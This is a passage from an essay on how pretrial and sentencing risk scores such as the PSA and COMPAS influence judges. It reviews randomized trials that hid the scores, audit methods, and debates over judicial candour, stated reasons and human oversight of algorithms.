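Overall, the judge agreed with the tool 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, with a standard error of 2.0. The printout apparently made some decisions milder and others harsher, and these effects cancelled out, so the judge would have noticed no difference by checking only how often he or she set cash bail.

The final results cover cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports modest but statistically significant shifts towards the tool's recommendations. Among people who scored 5 for a new arrest, as Owen does, 58% received a signature bond when the printout was hidden and 45% when it was available. Most of the difference was in bail of $500 or less. Although the printout changed decisions, it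 had no detectable effect on new arrests, missed hearings or days in jail.

The prosecution and defence lawyers also had the printout in these cases, so some of its effect may have come through them. If a prosecutor asks for bail because of a score of 5 and the judge grants the request, the judge could truthfully say that she acted on the prosecutor's argument and paid no attention to the score.

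The design assumes that seeing the score in one case doesn't affect decisions in others. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt this. They note that only one judge took part in the trial that Imai and colleagues analysed. A judge who sees scores in only half of her cases might ignore them to treat everyone alike, or might guess the missing ones. Either habit would make the score look less influential than it would be if she saw it every time. Raji and Liu also model judges who respond less as the tool labels more people high risk, or as they see it make more mistakes. Researchers in other fields deal with such problems by varying the share of people treated in each group. A court could show some judges the score in a quarter of their cases and others in three-quarters.

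An accident can sometimes let researchers measure a score's influence without anyone withholding the score on purpose. In a large county in the western United States, child welfare software could display a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used about 130,000 records to compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed. They found that teams took up fewer low-risk reports when the score was available, but they found no such effect for higher-risk reports. The score's influence also faded over time. The comparison is valid only if morning and afternoon decisions would otherwise have followed the same trend.

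### Showing a different score

Researchers can also vary which score an official sees. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, did this with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models of similar accuracy that scored applicants' chance of admission from 1 to 10, and chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw. The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, sometimes by several points.

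The admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher when the higher of an applicant's two scores was shown, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data rule out an effect much above one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4% of the applicants on whom the models disagreed, so an effect of one point would still raise their chances by about a quarter.

Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which Lee and colleagues take as evidence that the scores influenced decisions. But the models were trained to predict admissions from past decisions, so their scores would have partly matched the officers' choices even if no officer had seen them. The random assignment is much better evidence, and it suggests that showing officers one score rather than another made little difference to their decisions.

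The experiment doesn't show that the officers ignored the scores. Lee and colleagues point out that they may have given the scores little weight, or real weight while discounting small differences. Every applicant also had a score on display, so the experiment can't show what the officers would have done without one. It could test an officer's claim that a slightly higher score wouldn't have changed the decision, but not a judge's claim, as in *Loomis*, that the sentence would have been the same with no score at all.

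### Using past decisions

A court that has never hidden its scores can still estimate the influence of a tool's recommendations from its records if the tool has a cut-off. Suppose a tool recommends probation for anyone who scores 30 or less, and judges give probation to 48% of people who score 30 and 36% of people who score 31. These two groups should be very similar, so most of the difference of 12 percentage points probably comes from the recommendation. If the probation rate falls by about two percentage points with each extra point of score elsewhere on the scale, the recommendation accounts for roughly ten of the twelve.

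This method fails if staff can adjust people's answers to get them under the cut-off, or if another rule changes at the same score. It also works less well for a simple tool like the PSA, because a single point can represent an extra conviction, so people on either side of a cut-off may differ in ways that matter to a judge. Even when the method works, it only measures how the recommendation influenced decisions about people near the cut-off, and can't show how the score affected decisions about someone far above it.

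Another option is to use policy capturing to audit one judge's past decisions. But in Dane County, harsher decisions went with higher scores even when the judge hadn't seen them, so a simple model would have given the scores a weight in those cases too. If the court has hidden some scores at random, researchers can separate the score's influence from that of the facts behind it:

$$Y = b_0 + b_1S + b_2Z + b_3(S \times Z) + e$$

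Here $Y$ is how strict the decision was, $S$ is the score, and $Z$ is 1 if the judge saw it and 0 if she didn't. The weight $b_1$ shows how closely her decisions follow the score when she can't see it, and $b_3$ shows how much more closely they follow it when she can. The term $b_2$ allows for the possibility that seeing the printout makes her stricter or more lenient, whatever the score. If she says she pays no attention to scores, $b_2$ and $b_3$ should both be close to zero.

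Even without hidden scores, researchers can use a statistical model of judges' decisions to test other things judges say. Fogliato and colleagues fitted such a model to sentencing decisions in Pennsylvania and found that each step up in the seriousness of the offence raised the odds of incarceration by 63%. Among people charged with drug offences, judges incarcerated 68% of those facing felonies and 21% of those facing misdemeanours, although the two groups were rearrested at almost the same rate. If judges there said they decided mainly on risk, the claim would be hard to believe, at least for the group as a whole.

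A model can mislead if it assumes a judge is more consistent than she is. Research reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges released defendants with a 75% risk of crime at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk, and didn't follow a consistent threshold. Owen's judge says she holds people only when the risk is above 30%. If her past decisions don't fit any consistent threshold, an auditor would have reason to doubt her description, but would also have trouble saying how the score affects her decisions.

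### Four hundred statements

These comparisons can expose false statements without anyone knowing what a judge was thinking. Suppose some judges see the score in 1,000 cases and decide another 1,000 comparable cases without it. They detain 400 defendants in the first set and 300 in the second. When asked about the 400, the judges say they would have detained every one of them without the score.

If they were right about all 400, they would have detained at least 400 of the first thousand without the score. Judging by the second thousand, they would have detained only about 300, so at least about 100 of the statements must be false.

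The figure is approximate because the two groups could differ by chance. The difference in detention rates is 0.10, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{1000} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{1000}} \approx 0.021.$$

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 0.042, so the 95% interval for the minimum runs from roughly 58 to 142 false statements.

There could be many more, because the score may also have led judges to release people they would otherwise have held. Each row below fits the same 400 and 300 detentions:

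| Detained either way | Detained only because of the score | Released only because of the score | Released either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 0 | 600 |
| 250 | 150 | 50 | 550 |
| 0 | 400 | 300 | 300 |

The last row is far-fetched, since it would mean the score reversed most of the decisions. But the totals alone can't rule it out, and they can't show which statements are false or whether anyone was lying.

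Sorting the cases by the tool's recommendation can reveal false statements that don't show up in the overall totals. Suppose the Dane County judge had said of every cash bail order made with the printout, "I would have set it anyway." The overall totals would suggest that at least about four of these 243 statements were false, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in the cases where the tool recommended cash bail, the judge set it 173 times with the printout, and the cases where the printout was hidden suggest about 145 such orders without it. At least about 28 of those 173 statements would therefore have been false, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 53.

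### One defendant's case

If one of the 400 detained people in the invented example is picked at random, the chance that the score changed the decision is at least about one in four. That would matter to someone reviewing the court's use of the tool, but it would not have helped Loomis much, because he needed clear and convincing evidence about his own sentence.

The odds can be much higher for particular kinds of case. If judges detained 5% of people like Owen without the score and 50% with it, the score would account for at least nine in ten of the detentions made with it. But to measure such a difference, a court would need many defendants of Owen's age with similar charges and records, and few courts have enough.

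PBS Wisconsin reported on a Dane County hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date. The official deciding bail called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, saying he would "go along with" the PSA. The trial can show how often the printout changed decisions in cases with similar scores, but not whether it changed this one.

Recording a provisional decision before the official sees the score comes closer. If Owen's judge writes "release", sees the score of 5 and then sets cash bail, the change is direct evidence about his own case. But she might have changed her mind just by thinking about it again. A court could estimate how often that happens by sometimes asking judges to reconsider a case without showing them anything new.

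### What measurement costs

Hiding a score withholds information that the court adopted the tool to provide. Dane County withheld the PSA for half of eligible defendants for two and a half years, and began printing it for all those in custody in January 2020, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The final results suggest that withholding it did little harm overall, but nobody could have known that when the trial began. The last digit of a case number determined whether the judge saw the score, which could matter a good deal to an individual defendant. A person who scored 5 was better off if the judge didn't see the printout, while someone with a low score had more to gain from it. Lee and colleagues avoided withholding scores, but the people deciding on some applications still saw the less favourable of two scores.

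Asking a judge for a first estimate delays the score by only a minute or two, but she may stick to that estimate, just as she may stick to reasons she wrote in advance. The participants in the study by Fogliato and colleagues moved further towards the tool, which is reassuring, but they were anonymous and earned more for accurate answers. A judge whose first estimate goes into the court file may not want a lawyer to see that a number changed her mind. The court could keep first estimates out of the file and use them only for research, but then they wouldn't help the defendant. First estimates can also be useful for more than measuring the score's influence. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) used some of the same data in arguing that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy.

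A single judge may also decide too few cases to give a precise estimate of the score's influence on her decisions. If she detains 40% of defendants in 200 cases with the score and 30% in 200 cases without it, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 19 percentage points. With 100 cases of each kind, the interval includes zero. By the time she has decided enough cases, she may have changed how she uses the score, as the child welfare teams did.

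Judges may resist being studied individually, especially if the results could be used against them in an election or on appeal. A finding that at least 28 of a judge's statements were false would sound like an accusation of lying, even if all of them were sincere. Results for a whole court are less threatening and need fewer cases from each judge, but they can't show whether a particular judge describes her own decisions accurately.

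### Showing officials their own results

Giving such figures privately to the judge they describe could make them more welcome. She could learn, for example, that for people who score 5, she sets cash bail 13 percentage points more often when she sees the printout than when she doesn't. She lacks this comparison at work, and she could use it the next time someone asks how scores affect her.

The Dane County Community Justice Council received the results of the county's trial in January 2024, according to its *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024). A court can learn from such results how a tool affects its decisions, but none of the studies described here tests whether officials describe their own decisions better after seeing their own figures.

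The closest evidence concerns accuracy. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, participants' opinions of their own accuracy matched their real accuracy only in the part where they learned after each case whether the person had been arrested again. Feedback about influence might help in the same way, but it would arrive months later and describe an average. A judge who had seen her figures could say more accurately how scores usually affect her, but she would still have to guess whether the 5 had changed her decision about Owen.

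## Are stated reasons worth having if they are not the causes?

Comparing decisions made with and without a score can show how scores influence a court, but a defendant usually gets only the judge's stated reasons. Those reasons may not have caused the decision. They can still be valuable because other people can dispute them and hold the judge to them later, but they can also hide a cause that the defendant needed to know about.

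### Bound by Monday's reason

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in a 1995 article, *Giving Reasons*, that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), he gives the example of a man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast, which implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. A court that gives a reason likewise says something about cases it hasn't seen yet. Schauer compares this to making a promise, because other people rely on what the court said. The court can still depart from its reason if it finds a relevant difference or a stronger reason on the other side.

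A stated reason can commit a decision-maker even if it did not cause the decision. Schauer accepts that many judicial opinions support a decision that the judge reached on other grounds, but he thinks they still commit the court.

Suppose Owen's judge sets cash bail on Monday and says she can't accept a signature bond from someone who has missed a hearing without explaining why, as Owen did last year. On Thursday she sees Nadia, who has the same charge and record as Owen, including an unexplained missed hearing. Nadia is 43, and she scores 4 for a new arrest where Owen scored 5, because the PSA adds points for youth. The judge is about to release Nadia on a signature bond when the prosecutor repeats what the judge said about Owen.

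The judge can set cash bail for Nadia too, explain what makes the two cases different, or admit that one missed hearing isn't enough for cash bail. If she admits that, Owen's lawyer can ask her to reconsider his bail. If the only differences she can find are Nadia's age and lower score, she has reason to suspect that the missed hearing didn't decide Owen's case. She might never have suspected this by thinking about Owen alone.

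This works only if the reason is specific, since "flight risk" could fit both defendants or neither. Someone also has to remember the reason, and Owen's lawyer may not be in court on Thursday. Consistency can also make matters worse. If one missed hearing was a poor reason to set bail that Owen couldn't pay, doing the same to Nadia would repeat the mistake.

Courts don't always keep these commitments. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court struck down agreements that kept people from owning homes because of their race. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes an act of the state whenever the state's courts enforce it. Schauer points out that the Court was later unwilling to apply that reason to every will or trespass claim involving racial discrimination.

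Krotoszynski (2022), in *On the Importance of Being Earnest*, argues that some constitutional rules constrain federal judges effectively because they reflect sincere reasoning. Judges faithfully apply the rule against stopping the press from publishing, for example, but Supreme Court justices break their own rules about following precedent more often than they keep them. If sincerity makes the difference, whether a judge believes her reason may matter more than whether it caused her decision. Owen's judge could be wrong about what caused her decision and still feel bound by the reason she gave. If she had cited the missed hearing as a pretext, she would have less reason to care about it on Thursday.

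### Living up to a reason

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that people use reasons mainly to justify themselves and to persuade others. That would help explain why people often misreport how they reached a decision. Mercier and Sperber also think we should judge rationality by looking at groups rather than individuals, and an essay on Response-ability.tech suggests treating transparency the same way. In court, this would mean relying less on the judge's self-knowledge and more on lawyers and other judges to test the reasons she gives, though they have little chance to do that in a five-minute bail hearing.

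Some philosophers argue that a false account of one's reasons can become true later, through what they call "mindshaping". Someone who explains a decision commits herself to thinking and acting as a person with that reason would, and others will criticise her if she doesn't. Owen's judge may therefore start to take missed hearings as seriously as she said she did, even if the score, rather than the missed hearings, led to her decision on Monday. Her explanation would be wrong about Owen's case but would help lawyers predict her later decisions.

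Follow-ups to the card trick, in which people defended a face they had rejected, give this idea some support. When people chose between the same two faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended. Strandberg and colleagues similarly misled people about which side of a political question they had supported. Many people didn't notice, and their attitudes were still different a week later, especially if they had given reasons for the view that wasn't theirs.

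These results show that people stick to a choice, but not that they stick to the reason they gave for it. We don't know, for example, whether someone who praised a woman's dark hair went on to prefer dark-haired women. Supporters of the idea also point out that people seldom accuse each other of acting against their stated reasons, which suggests that most people live up to them. In a bail court, though, the lack of accusations may only mean that nobody has compared the orders. Even if the judge follows her stated reason in later cases, that doesn't help Owen, who is already in jail.

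### When a good reason hides a bad score

Suppose that a week after the bail hearing, a clerk discovers that the score of 5 on Owen's printout belonged to another man and that Owen's own score should have been lower. His lawyer asks for a new hearing. The judge sincerely replies that she set bail because Owen had missed an earlier hearing. His file confirms that he missed it, and the law allows her to consider it. But if the 5 made her see the missed hearing as a sign of a habit, Owen is in jail because of another man's record.

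If the judge had given no reason, Owen's lawyer could have argued that nobody knew how the wrong score had affected the decision. A plausible reason makes that argument much harder to win, even though it doesn't show that the score made no difference.

A different judge could decide Owen's bail again without seeing the wrong score, and nobody would have to work out what had influenced the first judge. But Owen still wouldn't know whether the mistake was why he spent a week in jail, which would matter if he wanted compensation. If the same mistake affected hundreds of people, new hearings would also be expensive, and the court would want to know which decisions the wrong score had changed.

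### Lying, leaving things out and being wrong

Legal scholars have long debated whether judges must be candid. Most think they must, but they disagree about what candour requires. David Shapiro, in a 1987 defence of judicial candour, wrote that the problem arises only when a judge "writes or supports a statement he does not believe to be so". Micah Schwartzman, who defended a principle of judicial sincerity in 2008, called the idea "surprisingly controversial". Fallon (2017), in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, quotes both.

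By Shapiro's test, Owen's judge lies if she knows the score influenced her and says it didn't. If she mistakenly believes that the missed hearing influenced her, she has been candid, but Owen is just as misinformed. A duty of candour therefore can't ensure that judges correctly report what caused their decisions. Punishing dishonest judges wouldn't prevent sincere mistakes, and it would be unfair to treat a judge as a liar just because a comparison with other cases suggests that her statement was false.

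The judge might also know that the score was decisive but mention only the missed hearing. Fallon distinguishes the obligation of candour from the ideal. Judges are obliged to use only arguments they believe to be valid, to avoid deliberately misleading readers, and to try to show how they could have found their reasons adequate. If they do that, they normally breach no duty by leaving out other parts of their thinking, even parts that decided the case. But they fall short of the ideal, which includes disclosing the moral and policy views that motivated them.

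On this view, Owen's judge might meet her obligation without mentioning the score, as long as she didn't mean to mislead anyone. But Fallon is mainly concerned with how Supreme Court justices reason about law, and there is a stronger case for requiring judges to disclose a risk score. Owen can't do much about his judge's political philosophy, but if he knows she used a score, he can check the age and record it was based on and point out any errors.

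Fallon also notes that Scott Altman, in a 1990 article, defended judges who don't examine their own motives, though not judges who dissemble. Judges who never ask themselves whether scores sway them can go on sincerely denying it. But introspection detects bias poorly, so asking might not help them much. Fallon's ideal also calls for judges to examine the legal and factual arguments closely, which they can do without introspection. For instance, Owen's judge could ask how much of Owen's score of 5 comes from his age, 21.

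### How a judge's reasons can protect a tool

Stated reasons are also the most visible sign that a person, rather than a formula, made the decision. Many governments allow algorithms only if a person oversees each decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other documents with such provisions. They include a Canadian rule that a person must make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI, and a Washington State law that requires "meaningful human review" of certain decisions based on facial recognition.

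Green, who also ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, argues that these policies assume people can do something that most research suggests they can't do reliably. The policies then make flawed tools look acceptable, because someone is supposed to catch the mistakes. When a tool does cause harm, its maker and the agency that bought it can blame the official who made the final decision. If Owen's wrong score came from a fault in the software, the company could point out that his judge gave her own reasons for setting bail.

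People sometimes correct an algorithm's advice, as the doctors in the sepsis experiment and a few of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did. But most of the judges in that study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and an adequate reason in the file doesn't show whether the judge who wrote it was one of the few who did better. Green's main complaint, that governments rely on human oversight without checking whether it works, still applies.

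Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a tool in writing before using it, with evidence that any planned human oversight is effective. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. This justification is also a stated reason, but it comes from the agency and concerns evidence that other people can examine. Owen still wouldn't know whether the 5 had changed his judge's mind, but the process might have kept a bad tool out of her court.

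### The double standard

Eric Loomis complained that he couldn't examine the formula behind his COMPAS scores. He also couldn't examine how the judge, Scott Horne, had weighed the facts of the case, which defendants have no legal right to do. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018) that people often demand more transparency from algorithms than any human could provide. A judge can say which factors mattered, but the mental process that weighted them stays hidden, and appeal courts can review a judge's discretion only within narrow limits.

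Zerilli and colleagues think that algorithms should still provide the kind of explanation we accept from people, which usually names a few important factors, and that the standard should depend on how much is at stake. In one of their examples, an insurer tells a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. They would accept a stricter standard for algorithms if algorithms became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

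The insurer's explanation is a counterfactual claim, like Horne's claim that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS. But an auditor can test the insurer's claim by rerunning the formula and can't rerun Horne's decision, so we have more reason to trust the insurer's explanation.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a stricter standard for algorithms. They discuss the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. The plane's software relied heavily on a single sensor, which wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, so the software pushed the nose down. We could say in human terms that the software "believed" the plane was climbing, but to prevent another crash, engineers need to know about the design that let one faulty sensor cause it. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that people have more responsibility for what algorithms do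 because people design them and can change them much more easily than they can change a brain.

They also argue that human-style explanations can fail altogether for some complex systems, such as an image classifier that combines the colours of pixels in ways that match no human concept. This matters less for the tools that most courts use. The PSA, for example, is a points tally that anyone can explain in full. The argument about responsibility does apply to these tools, and it supports Loomis's complaint, because a company had chosen to keep the formula secret.

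Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* gives a different reason for a stricter standard. Hill agrees that human thinking is opaque, but says it is opaque in stable and familiar ways, whereas AI systems differ from one another and change quickly. For example, human racism is fairly predictable, but an opaque algorithm could discriminate in a new way that nobody thinks to look for.

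The COMPAS violence scale partly supports this worry, since a judge might not suspect that "high risk" often reflects a defendant's youth. But Hill's contrast doesn't fit simple risk tools very well. Virginia's sentencing figures show that judges are far from uniform, while a fixed points tally gives the same score to everyone with the same record.

### When a judge and a score decide together

These arguments mostly compare a person who decides with an algorithm that decides. In Owen's case, a formula produced a score and a judge then made the decision. If the formula and the judge each have to meet only the standard that Zerilli and colleagues propose, the printout could list his age and pending charge as factors that raised the score, and the judge could say that she set bail because he had missed a hearing. Both explanations might meet that standard, but neither would tell Owen how the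 score had influenced the judge's thinking.

The stricter standard that Günther and Kasirzadeh defend would let him see exactly how the points added up to 5, but it wouldn't reveal any more about the judge. A court also designs the procedure that brings scores to judges, though, and it can change that procedure much more easily than it can change how judges think. If the court is responsible for what it designs, that should include what the printout shows and when the judge sees it, as well as the formula.

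*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) makes a related argument about AI's role. It opposes uses that leave people merely checking an AI's output, but accepts opaque systems in other roles, even in high-risk decisions, if someone can still explain the decision. Whether Owen's judge passes this test depends on what "explain" means. She can easily give reasons that justify setting bail, but it is much harder for her to explain how the score affected her interpretation of his missed hearing.

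Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2018 that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect than in human judgement. Auditors can rerun a formula to look for discrimination, whereas a judge's stated reasons may hide it. Suppose a judge sets cash bail for white defendants after two missed hearings but for Black defendants after one. Either rule would be defensible if applied to everyone, so each order would have an adequate reason, and an appeal court reviewing a single case would find nothing wrong.

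A score can help expose this kind of discrimination even though the judge makes the final decision, because it lets researchers compare defendants whom the tool rated the same, as Albright did in Kentucky. The comparison is imperfect because the score may be biased or omit something relevant, but it can reveal a pattern that the reasons in any single case would not show.

### What each purpose needs

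For most appeals, a reason that justifies the decision is enough. The court can check that Owen missed a hearing and that the law allows a judge to set bail because of it. But if he argues that the judge relied on something the law forbids, such as his race, the court needs to know what caused the decision, and a good justification doesn't establish that.

Consistency also requires only a justifying reason, as long as it is specific enough to apply to the next defendant. Nadia's lawyer and the prosecutor can argue about the reason the judge gave on Monday without knowing what the judge was thinking.

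To show that his score is wrong, Owen needs to know which facts went into it and how many points each one added. This is a causal report about a calculation, which he can check without the judge's help. If he also wants to show that the wrong score put him in jail, he needs to know what the judge would have done without it, and her own answer is weak evidence. He can avoid that question by getting a new hearing before another judge, unless he wants compensation for the time he has already spent in jail.

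A public audit needs to find out how scores affect decisions, and it can measure this without relying on judges' own accounts of what influenced them. Their stated reasons are still useful because the audit can test them. If judges say they set bail because of missed hearings, but treat people with high scores more harshly when they can see the scores, an auditor will know their stated reasons are incomplete.
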